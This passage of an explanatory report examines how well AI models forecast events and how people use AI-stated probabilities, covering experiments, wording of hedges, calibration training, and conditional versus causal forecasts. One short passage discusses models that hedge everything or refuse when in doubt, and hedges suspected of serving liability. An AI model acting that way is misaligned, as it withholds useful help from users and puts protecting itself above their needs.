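Much less is known about how well AI systems forecast distant events. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all settled between January and May 2026, and Astral Codex Ten notes that there is little data on long-term forecasts. None of today's systems has existed for five years, so none has a record on five-year questions. The tournament results were therefore of very little use for judging the assistant's estimate that the mortgage buyer had a 40% chance of selling her flat within five years.

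### What an ordinary assistant can do

Most people who ask for a probability use a general assistant, often with a single question and no special instructions. The systems that match the best human forecasters use elaborate scaffolds, which are software built around a model. Metaculus can estimate the difference in accuracy because it also enters its own simple test bots in its forecasting tournaments.

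The best of these simple bots came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 that fall, and 18th out of 173 in the spring of 2026. The specialized bots seem to have pulled ahead, but the comparison exaggerates how much their procedures contributed, because the simple bot in 18th place used GPT-5.1, while most of the leading teams that answered a survey used the newer GPT-5.4.

The simple bots look excellent or ordinary against people, depending on which entrants are counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the best-placed bot in the spring Metaculus Cup came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. It was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

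Metaculus's estimate of the lag, nine months for a good scaffold, was about nine months old by July 2026, and several people in the field told Astral Codex Ten that it was too low. In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialized systems and expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

In July, Astral Codex Ten projected that the best specialized systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for the professionals, and that AI systems were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the specialized systems would catch up around the end of 2026 and ordinary models in the fall of 2027. By November, Alexander expected ordinary models to catch up almost a year sooner. He gives no measurements to support the new estimate, and neither estimate comes from a test of the assistants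 as people use them.

How someone uses an assistant can matter as much as which assistant they choose. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the version that reasoned more did better in every pair. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3, an increase larger than the gap between the best and tenth-best of Metaculus's own bots.

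Web access helps too, if the model uses it. In the World Cup test, searching improved the average score from 0.535 to 0.512 and was the only change to the set-up that clearly improved the forecasts. But one of the seven models searched only 48% of the time when it could.

An ordinary model with search can match the professionals in a field with plenty of public information. Two hours before kickoff, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.497 and the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498. The share of forecasts whose explanations mentioned betting odds or markets was 60 percentage points higher for models with web access. As with the central bank's rate decision, part of the accuracy probably came from people who had already bet on the outcome. An assistant can't find odds for a question that nobody is betting on, such as whether a particular traveller will cancel a trip.

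## Do people judge and decide better when an assistant gives them probabilities?

A good forecast helps people only if they use it well. The traveller with a 22% chance of cancelling could ignore the number, or read it as "probably not" and skip the flexible ticket. In most experiments, people judge better with an AI's advice than without it. But when researchers compared advice that included a probability with advice alone, the probability made no clear difference to people's accuracy.

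### Forecasting with a chatbot

For *AI-augmented predictions* (2025), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the ruble's exchange rate, the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea, and the number of commercial flights on December 31. Everyone could consult a chatbot. Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best models at the time, which the researchers instructed to reason like a superforecaster for one group and to be overconfident and neglect base rates for the other. The control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

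The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the actual figure, on a scale that made the six questions comparable. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the careful assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the overconfident one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance.

One question makes that comparison less clear. It asked for the computing speed of the Bitcoin network, and some participants may have given the price of a bitcoin instead. When the researchers excluded this question, which they decided to do after seeing the data, the careful assistant reduced the error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Both assistants beat the control with or without that question.

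The study doesn't establish that probabilities help even when they are bad. Its participants forecast quantities, so it doesn't show how people use a figure like 65%. Each participant also gave only a single best guess, so the scores can't show whether the overconfident assistant made its users too sure of themselves.

A rough number may have been enough to help. Before the researchers trimmed extreme answers, the groups' average errors on some questions differed by up to a factor of a thousand. When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant directly for the number of flights, its answer was 46% too high. Even a forecast that poor is a great help to someone who has no idea how many planes fly in a day.

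Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that discussing the numbers with a capable model made people think harder. Their study can't show whether this is right, because the control group's chatbot was weaker and neither gave nor discussed forecasts. Xu and colleagues also note that the study doesn't isolate the cause of the gain. Everyone had a chatbot, so the 24% and 28% are improvements over people with a weak assistant.

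### The same kind of advice with and without a probability

A more direct test is to show two groups the AI's answers and only one of them the probabilities. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using ChatGPT-5 and logic questions from the American law school entrance test. They chose questions so that the model was right on six out of ten, which means a person who accepted every answer would have got 60% right. The 20 people who saw only the answers got 48.5% right, and the 20 who also saw a probability for each option got 47.0% right.

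The probabilities seem to have made people more skeptical of the model's answers, both right and wrong. People who saw them corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% among those who didn't, but accepted only 55.0% of its right answers, compared with 62.5%. A third group saw the model's written explanations instead and got 72.5% right.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found no gain on hard medical questions either. Participants read eight answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them wrong, and could check them on the web. Those who also saw a percentage for the model's uncertainty got 61.7% right, compared with 65.7% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The model produced the percentages itself, and the researchers suspect that these often understated its uncertainty. The result may therefore be weak evidence about the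 effect of more accurate probabilities.

With 20 or 48 people in a group, these experiments could easily miss a gain of a few points, so they don't show that the probabilities were useless. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 100 people solved visual puzzles, most of them with an AI's help. People without help got 24.6% right, and the four groups with help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw probabilities scored highest, but the differences among the four could be due to chance.

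The researchers then applied a simple rule to that group's results. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI's highest probability was far enough above its second highest, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It got 69.5% right. That figure may be too high because they applied the rule after the experiment, but it suggests that the probabilities contained information that people failed to use.

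### Adopting, checking or developing a forecast

An average can hide large differences in how people use an assistant. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot study in Berkeley in which teams of three forecast yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 could use one of four language models. Team members talked to each other, but each gave their own probability.

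Afterwards, Ming sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Some adopted the model's answer with little thought of their own. Others used the model to check a guess they had already made. A third group developed the forecast in a back-and-forth with the model, exploring what might prevent the expected outcome while the model supplied the data.

| Forecasters | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
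|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Checked their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Developed a forecast with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone (average) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 AI users together averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than people without AI and much worse than the models alone. Those who checked their own guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time, so they must often have been confident in the wrong direction. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their reasoning rather than to challenge it.

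It is unclear why the people who adopted the model's answers scored so much worse than the models did. But they seem to have benefited from the answers. Ming gave another 30 people a model that asked questions and withheld its answers. Among them, those who would otherwise have adopted the model's answers scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. This model was a version of the weakest of the four, so withholding the answers may not be the only reason for that score.

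The nine people who did best may have been better forecasters to begin with. They scored much higher than the other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's points of view. Among the people without AI, those who scored higher on each of these traits also tended to forecast more accurately. Teammates also influenced one another, so the nine people provide less evidence than nine independent forecasters would. Researchers would have to assign people a way of working to find out whether it matters. Ming hopes to do this in a larger study.

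### Knowing one's own ability

People can't decide how much weight to give an AI's probability unless they know how good their own judgment is. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They showed 732 people 160 photographs and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21. For half the photographs, 493 participants also saw a percentage from an image-recognition model. The researchers told them the model was calibrated, and better than the average person but worse than the best. Nobody learned the true ages during the task.

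Without AI, people's judgments fell on the correct side of 50% in 65.5% of cases. The model's percentages raised this by 6.9 points. People with less ability gained more, as did better-calibrated people, whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. The estimated gain was nearly 10 points for someone one standard deviation below average in ability and one above average in calibration, and less than 3 points for someone with the opposite profile.

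About 80% of participants were overconfident when they worked alone. More confident participants lost most when the model was right, presumably because they overrode it, while less confident participants lost most when it was wrong. The model was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and 68% of the people with AI did worse than they would have by copying it every time.

Better self-knowledge might therefore help as much as better AI. Accuracy across the middle half of participants spanned 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 points with it. Caplin and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that the range would shrink to 2.3 points if everyone were perfectly calibrated, but they did not train anyone to be calibrated.

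The experiment used an image classifier and gave a percentage to everyone who got advice, so it can't show that "70%" works better than a plain "over 21". The need to know one's own ability should also apply to chatbots, where that ability is probably harder to judge. Caplin's participants did the same task 160 times with an adviser whose quality they knew, whereas the mortgage buyer doesn't know how her reading of a contract compares with the assistant's.

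### Learning to correct a biased number

A miscalibrated assistant could be acceptable if users learned to correct for its bias mentally, as Platt scaling does with a formula. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can. Each of 200 participants watched 50 one-second clips of moving dots. After each clip, a simulated AI named the more common color and stated its confidence, and the participant judged whether the AI was right. The colors were actually equally common and the AI was right half the time, so participants could beat chance only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. They found out immediately after each judgment whether it was correct.

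| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 clips | Correct judgments, last 10 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly in line with its accuracy | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Higher when it was wrong | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a straight line in log-odds, the same form that Platt scaling uses. The line converts the AI's stated confidence into the participant's estimate of the probability that the AI is right. The line's height represents the participant's general trust in the AI, and its slope represents how strongly the participant responds to differences in the AI's confidence. After each clip, both change in proportion to the difference between the participant's estimate and the outcome. A participant who gave the AI an 80% chance of being right and then saw it fail would lower the line by some fraction of 0.8.

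At the start, people read a stated 50% as about 65%. By the end, the average participant with the overconfident AI read 60% as roughly 32% and 80% as roughly 88%. People had learned which stated probabilities meant that AI was probably wrong and which meant it was probably right.

The last condition was much harder. In it, 44% of participants were right on no more than 60% of the final 20 clips, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. On average, they had stopped responding to the AI's confidence but had not learned that higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. On misleading questions, real models can also be more confident when they are wrong, as some were when they guessed an author's age from a piece of writing.

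### How often a chat user finds out

Li and Steyvers's participants saw 50 outcomes in about nine minutes. The AI's confidence was also unusually informative, so someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time. Li and Steyvers warn that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or not at all, as is usual in a chat. The mortgage buyer waits three months to find out about the rate cut and up to five years to find out about selling the flat. If she learns the outcome of one estimate a week, 50 will take almost a year, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

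People can also check answers themselves, but they do it selectively. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 14 said they always verified the answers, and 39 said they never did. One of the least common ways of checking was to ask the chatbot how confident it was. A user who finds an error in an answer given without a stated confidence learns that the assistant can be wrong, but not how often it is right when it says it is 90% confident.

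People who choose which answers to check also get a distorted picture of the assistant's record. A confident answer that looks right is easy to leave unchecked, so people never discover some confident mistakes. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, confident mistakes reduced people's trust in the overconfident AI the most.

Some chat users do get quick feedback. A programmer who runs the assistant's code may see within minutes whether it works, and could plausibly learn to adjust for the assistant's over- or underconfidence on that kind of task. But when a model's confidence hardly varies, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on the folder of documents, nobody can use it to tell which answers to doubt.

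### Confidence drifts toward the AI's

An AI's stated confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgments. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 270 people predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with a statistical model, then 40 alone again. On the 40 cases where people had the model, it was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%. The people were right 64% of the time over the whole experiment.

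In the shared cases, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the model's. Their average confidence still moved toward the model's, and it stayed closer after the model was removed. Some people became more confident and others less, but their accuracy did not change.

Moving closer to the model's confidence made calibration worse for most participants, because 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the model during the shared cases. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident than others, but that link disappeared once people had worked with the model.

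Feedback after every case weakened the drift, and people's confidence in the last 40 cases was no longer significantly closer to the model's than at the start. The experiment had no comparison group that worked without seeing the model's confidence, so practice may account for part of the change.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports a November 2026 experiment that does have such a comparison. The 300 participants judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 pictures and saw the correct answer after each, then judged 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test without answers or predictions.

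All three groups saw predictions from the same image classifier, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and the third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group with the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its reliability term, the part of the Brier score that measures miscalibration, fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, while the term hardly changed in the other two groups. At the start, participants were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. The recalibrated AI gave probabilities that extreme on more than 80% of the pictures, which suited its own accuracy but would be overconfident for beginners.

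In the fitted curves, when people in the successful group said 90%, the true frequency was about 68% before they saw the AI and about 77% afterwards. They had become more cautious in general, but their ability to tell the two kinds of cell apart improved no more than the other groups' did.

Such a gain helps someone who acts when the probability crosses a high or low threshold, but not someone who only has to choose the more likely answer. The test also took place in the same session, so it is unknown whether the improvement lasts.

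Both experiments used classifiers that gave a number for each of a series of similar cases. A chat user sees fewer numbers, on more varied subjects, surrounded by text that may matter more than the numbers. If chat users' confidence drifts too, it will probably rise for many of them, because assistants so often state 90% or more. That would harm people who later judge similar questions alone and know less than the assistant.

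The one direct finding on chatbot answers, however, is that people who saw the model's percentage in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment were less confident in their own answers than people who didn't (4.09 versus 4.25 out of 5). The display showed the model's uncertainty instead of its confidence, which may have encouraged doubt. A five-point scale also can't show whether people moved toward the model's number or became more careful.

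## Should an assistant give a number, and how should it be worded?

An assistant that puts the chance of a rate cut at 65% can tell the mortgage buyer "65%", "likely", "between 55% and 75%" or "65 times out of 100", or it can start its answer with "I'm not sure, but". A number is the most useful of these when the buyer has a decision threshold to compare it with. But many people prefer words and find them more intuitive, and even experts often misread numerical probabilities, according to research reviewed in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024).

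### What "likely" means

In 1964 Sherman Kent, an analyst at the CIA, proposed fixed meanings for probability words because readers of intelligence reports understood them differently. "Probable" was to mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) recounts that researchers later asked people what such words meant to them and found some agreement with Kent's guidelines. The paper also found that the words had very little influence on the answers of early language models such as GPT-2 until the models were trained on examples.

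Newer models do attach probabilities to these words, but not always the same ones people do. *Lost in Translation* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that people take "likely" to mean about 65%, while models often put it above 80%. The study behind this trade-press article, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), is older than the article suggests. It compared people with models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE-4. The two GPT models matched people on some English words but not others, and the differences also depended on whether the prompt mentioned a man or a woman and whether it was in a Chinese context. Current models may use the words differently.

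If a chatbot says a refund will "likely" arrive by Friday, meaning 80%, and customers take that to mean 65%, refunds will arrive more often than they expect. Wilkinson worries about the reverse, that a customer will feel misled if the refund doesn't arrive. The misunderstanding can still be expensive. Suppose the mortgage buyer would choose the variable rate only if a cut is at least 70% likely. She should choose it at 80%, but she won't if she hears "likely" and takes it to mean 65%.

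The same gap matters when the user says "likely". If the buyer types that she is likely to sell the flat within five years, and means a 65% chance, the assistant may base its advice on 80%. She can avoid this by typing the number.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

Assistants often hedge without giving a probability. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of such hedges on 404 Americans, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search assistant. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and selected them so that half were wrong. All participants could search the web.

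One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but…"). A fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Right answers | Right answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% | 33.0% |
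| "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedge lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about 9 points. It also made people less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 without hedges), although they didn't rate the system's trustworthiness significantly lower. The impersonal hedge had weaker effects on agreement and accuracy, and those effects could be due to chance. The difference in accuracy between the two hedges could also be due to chance, so the experiment is only weak evidence that first-person wording works better.

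Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to get one. People became more accurate because they became more careful in general, which was a good policy with an assistant that was wrong half the time.

Hedging every answer would be a worse policy with a more accurate assistant. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92.9% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would add 0.8 points to their overall accuracy through the wrong answers and subtract 3.3 through the right ones. These differences come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise, but they show why an assistant needs to know which answers are doubtful rather than hedge them all.

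People also disagree about what a hedge means. Just over half of the 186 participants who saw hedges thought the system had trouble answering the question. Others suspected the hedge was there to avoid liability or to make the system seem more human. A person who thinks the hedge is there to avoid liability has little reason to check the answer.

### Wording that follows the model's confidence

Hedges should help more if they appear on answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). People read a model's answers and explanations, then estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's ordinary explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, though the answers were no more accurate.

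The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. With the new wording, people's estimates came closer to the model's actual accuracy (better calibration), and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones (better resolution). Kim and colleagues' random hedges could not have improved resolution, because they were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

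The result about length also matters when an answer includes a probability. If "60%" comes after six fluent paragraphs that all argue for the same answer, the paragraphs may persuade the user more than the number does. Asking for a short answer with a probability reduces that influence.

### One number for the whole answer, or several

The claims in a long answer are usually not equally certain. Suppose the answer about early repayment takes four steps, from the contract clause to national law. If the assistant is 95% sure of each step and the errors are independent, the probability that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The buyer can't tell from that single figure which step to check. A separate figure for each step would help her see where to look, but she may then think the whole answer is 95% certain.

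In the medical experiment described in the previous section, Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing uncertainty. Four groups of 48 people saw the same answers. The first group also saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. The second saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The third saw every word shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability. The fourth saw no indication of uncertainty.

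Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0%, against 67.4% with no uncertainty shown), whether the AI was right or wrong. The diagram made people check the AI's answers less. They clicked on the sources for 32% of questions, against 56% with no uncertainty shown, and searched the web less. They were also less confident in their own answers. None of the displays changed accuracy by more than chance could explain.

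Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. That would be a problem if the percentages were wrong, and they could be, because they came from the same model as the answer. The red shading is based on word probabilities, which depend partly on phrasing, so a false sentence in predictable language gets little red and may look as if someone had checked it.

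The three displays differed in design and in how the researchers obtained the uncertainty, so the level of detail alone may not explain the results. Still, the results count against the idea that showing uncertainty in more detail makes people more careful.

### Frequencies and ranges

"22%" and "22 in 100" are the same probability, but the second makes readers ask which hundred cases are meant. For the traveller who may cancel a trip, the assistant could say "22 out of 100 people with your kind of job and family cancel." This wording shows him which group the number is based on, so he can object if the group doesn't fit him. It also makes it harder to read 22% as "you won't cancel", since 22 people in the group do.

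A frequency is less natural for the rate cut, because there aren't a hundred central banks in the same position this June. The only obvious group to count is the assistant's own forecasts, so the assistant would have to say that about 65 in 100 of the events it gives a 65% chance happen. Without a record of those forecasts and their outcomes, that claim about its calibration is untested.

Pictures, like frequencies, can convey probabilities. A quantile dot plot shows a forecast, such as one for a house price, as a row of about 20 dots, each standing for an equally likely result. In a 2023 experiment on house valuation that Kim and colleagues describe, these plots made people slow down and think more analytically.

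A range for a quantity, such as "delivery between 2 and 4 pm", gives the span where the result should fall, and Wilkinson recommends this over "soon". The range also needs a probability, since a window that is right half the time is much less useful than one that is right nine times in ten. The probability also lets people check the assistant's ranges. If it gives many 80% ranges, about 80% of them should contain the true value.

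A range such as "between 4% and 40%" is harder to interpret. If the traveller has to choose now, only the average matters. If 4% and 40% are equally likely, the chance is 22%, and he should buy the flexible ticket, just as he would if he were given only the 22%. The range matters if he can find out more before he pays. In the earlier example, people who knew whether their own chance was 4% or 40% gained 50 euros on average, compared with 28 for people who knew only the 22%, so finding out first is worth up to 22 euros. If the range were 20% to 24%, finding out would be worth nothing, because he would buy the flexible ticket either way.

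An assistant can convey uncertainty better by naming what the estimate depends on than by giving only a range. For example, a traveller who is told "About 22%, but closer to 40% if your contract ends this summer" knows to check when the contract ends.

### Training a model for its readers

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed judging a text by the forecasts people make after reading it. They call a model linguistically calibrated for a reader if its texts enable that reader to make calibrated forecasts. The model can use numbers, words or a list of alternatives, as long as the reader's forecasts are calibrated.

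Suppose a doctor reads a note by the model and then has to say what the patient has. Let x be the question, z the text and y the right answer, and let f(x, z) be the probabilities that the doctor gives to the possible answers. The training aims to maximize the average of

log f(x, z)ᵧ

which is the logarithmic score of the doctor's forecast. Say that condition A is right in 60% of such cases and condition B in the other 40%. A text that leads the doctor to believe exactly this earns −0.67 on average. A text that makes the doctor 99% sure of A earns −1.85.

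Band and colleagues train the model in two steps. First, the model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model summarizes them in one paragraph that states how confident to be in each claim. If 90% of the paragraphs give one band as the answer to a music question and 5% give another, the summary gives the two bands roughly those probabilities. They then train the model to write such summaries directly.

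The second step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new paragraphs and gets the score above as its reward. Asking people to read them all would cost too much, so two smaller models stand in for the reader. One lists the answers a paragraph suggests, and the other estimates the probability a reader would give each answer. One penalty keeps the total of these probabilities close to 1, and another keeps the model's writing similar to what it produced after the first step.

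Band and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, using trivia questions, and compared the result with a version trained only to be factually correct. Readers of the linguistically calibrated model's output made forecasts that were much better calibrated and about as accurate or more so. The stated confidence varied widely from claim to claim, so the model hadn't just learned to repeat its average accuracy. The improvement held for human readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions outside the training data.

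It also held when the model wrote biographies, a task it had not been trained on. Its text on the racing car designer Rory Byrne gives 75% confidence that he was a chief designer for Formula 1 teams such as Ferrari and McLaren. It also says he may have been born in Ireland or Scotland, which leaves out the correct answer, South Africa.

In the biographies, the calibrated model's claims were also correct more often than those of the model trained for factual accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute this to the calibrated model's tendency to make less precise claims. Making claims less precise can raise a model's accuracy, but it gives the reader less information, and a measure of calibration doesn't penalize that loss.

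The definition depends on the reader. To score the biographies, the researchers had a language model turn phrases into probabilities, using a list of how people typically interpret them. Someone who reads "I believe" as near certainty would make badly calibrated forecasts from the same text. In the trivia test, the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, which patients and house buyers don't do.

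Later methods such as RLCR and Cacioli's train a model to attach a single percentage to its answer. A percentage is easier to score than a paragraph, but many people get their probabilities from paragraphs, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that the wording can mislead them.

### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and both want the models to be honest about uncertainty. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. They also don't want Claude to help in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way", and want it to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

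Their worry about defensive rules also applies to hedging. If Anthropic trained Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user's needs. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants suspected that motive behind the hedges they saw.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announces a version of its guidance organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A probability can serve both values because it expresses uncertainty and leaves the choice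 to the person who knows the stakes.

The new version also drops most of OpenAI's detailed rules on style. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that style should now depend more on what the user prefers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in substance. Expressing uncertainty was a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction, in the early-2025 version, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that guidelines are still defaults that the context can override. A user who wants percentages therefore has good reason to ask for them.

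These documents describe what the companies aim for. OpenAI states that its models in use do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that the developers' recent technical reports give no calibration figures, so users can't easily tell how far the models fall short in handling uncertainty.

### False precision

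The usual objection to numbers is that "63%" looks like a measurement when it may be little more than a guess. This is partly right. In Meyer and colleagues' test, rewording the question changed the models' stated confidence by several points, so the 3 in 63% probably means nothing.

Rounding avoids false precision with little loss of accuracy. If a forecast of p is calibrated, replacing it with r adds (p − r)² to the expected Brier score. Rounding to the nearest 10% moves a forecast by at most 5 points, so it adds at most 0.0025. If the assistant says "likely" to mean 80% and the reader takes it to mean 65%, the misreading adds 0.0225, nine times the maximum from rounding. Replacing a number with "likely" to avoid false precision can therefore add more error than it removes.

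Small probabilities are an exception. Someone who can spend 100 euros to prevent a loss of 5,000 euros breaks even on average if the risk is 2%, so they need to know whether it is 1% or 4%. Rounding both to "about 0%", or calling both "unlikely", hides whether the spending is worthwhile.

A more serious form of the objection is that the same number can rest on very different evidence. The 65% for a rate cut may come from market prices that thousands of traders helped set, while the 40% for selling the flat comes from a few details about the buyer's life. Neither number shows how good the evidence behind it is, and rounding it or replacing it with a word like "likely" doesn't help. The assistant also has to say where the estimate comes from.

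Numbers also make an assistant's forecasts easier to check later. If the bank doesn't cut its rate, nobody can say how wrong "likely" was, but a 65% estimate can be added to the assistant's track record. If an assistant marks nearly every answer 95%, though, "I'm fairly sure" would be just as informative and look less exact.

None of these experiments compared a number with a matching word in an ordinary chat, so the case for numbers rests mainly on what people can do with them. When a choice involves money or health, an assistant can easily give both the word and the number, along with the source: "A cut by the end of June is likely, about 65%, based mainly on today's market prices." In casual conversation, "probably" is often enough.

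## Can a forecast tell a user which option to choose?

The man choosing a flexible ticket needs only one probability, because the ticket doesn't change how likely he is to cancel. When a choice does affect the outcome, as with taking a course, changing jobs or marrying, the person needs to know how likely the outcome would be under each option if they chose that option.

An assistant may give a conditional forecast when the user needs a causal one, and the two look the same. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome Y in cases where a condition X holds, and its standard notation is P(Y | X). A causal forecast, written P(Y | do(X)), is the probability of Y if somebody chooses to bring X about.

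### A course that changes nothing

Suppose a man who has been out of work for two years is thinking about a bookkeeping course that costs 1,200 euros. He asks an assistant how likely he is to find a job within six months with the course and without it, but he doesn't mention how long he has been unemployed. The assistant finds accurate figures for 200 job seekers:

| Found a job within six months | Took the course | Didn't take it |
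|---|---|---|
| Worked within the past year | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Out of work for longer | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Everyone | 62 of 100 (62%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

The course has no effect, since the two percentages in each of the first two rows are the same. But people who worked recently are more likely both to enroll and to find a job, so people who took the course find jobs at a higher rate overall.

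The assistant gives the man a 62% chance of finding a job within six months if he takes the course and 38% if he doesn't. If finding a job in that time is worth 10,000 euros to him, the gain of 24 percentage points seems to be worth 2,400 euros, twice the price of the course. He enrolls, but his actual chance is 30% either way, so he wastes 1,200 euros. He could not have spotted the problem from the assistant's track record, because both numbers are calibrated conditional forecasts.

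To get a causal forecast from the table, the assistant has to compare people with similar work histories and then weight each group by its share of all job seekers, which is one half:

P(job | do(course)) = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

The same calculation without the course also gives 50%, so the difference disappears. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast one by one but feasible for an AI.

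This works only if the facts include everything important that affects both the choice and the outcome. If motivated people enroll more often and nobody has measured motivation, a useless course will still look useful. The assistant also mustn't hold constant anything the choice changes. If a course helps by getting people more interviews, comparing only people with the same number of interviews would hide that benefit.

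### Accurate forecasts that mislead

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single event. The model gave 62% if the United States passed a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. A policymaker could easily conclude that a pause would make such a disaster about eight times as likely.

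The model's explanation doesn't support that conclusion. The model put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, on the grounds that Congress would pass one only after a severe shock. The 62% therefore applies to a world in which something has already gone badly wrong. The author considers the estimate well reasoned but thinks a policymaker shouldn't have asked the question it answers.

A conditional forecast can even rank the options in the wrong order. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a party wants to know which nominee is more likely to win. An AI gives the radical candidate a 90% chance and the moderate 50%, because the party would nominate the radical only in an economic crisis, which voters would blame on the other party whoever ran. The moderate might still have a better chance than the radical in any given situation.

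Conditional forecasts are appropriate when the user can observe the condition but not control it. When the mortgage buyer asks how likely a rate cut is if inflation falls in April, she wants the assistant to consider everything the fall would reveal about the economy. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends the company's conditional feature for such questions and a separate causal feature when the user chooses the condition.

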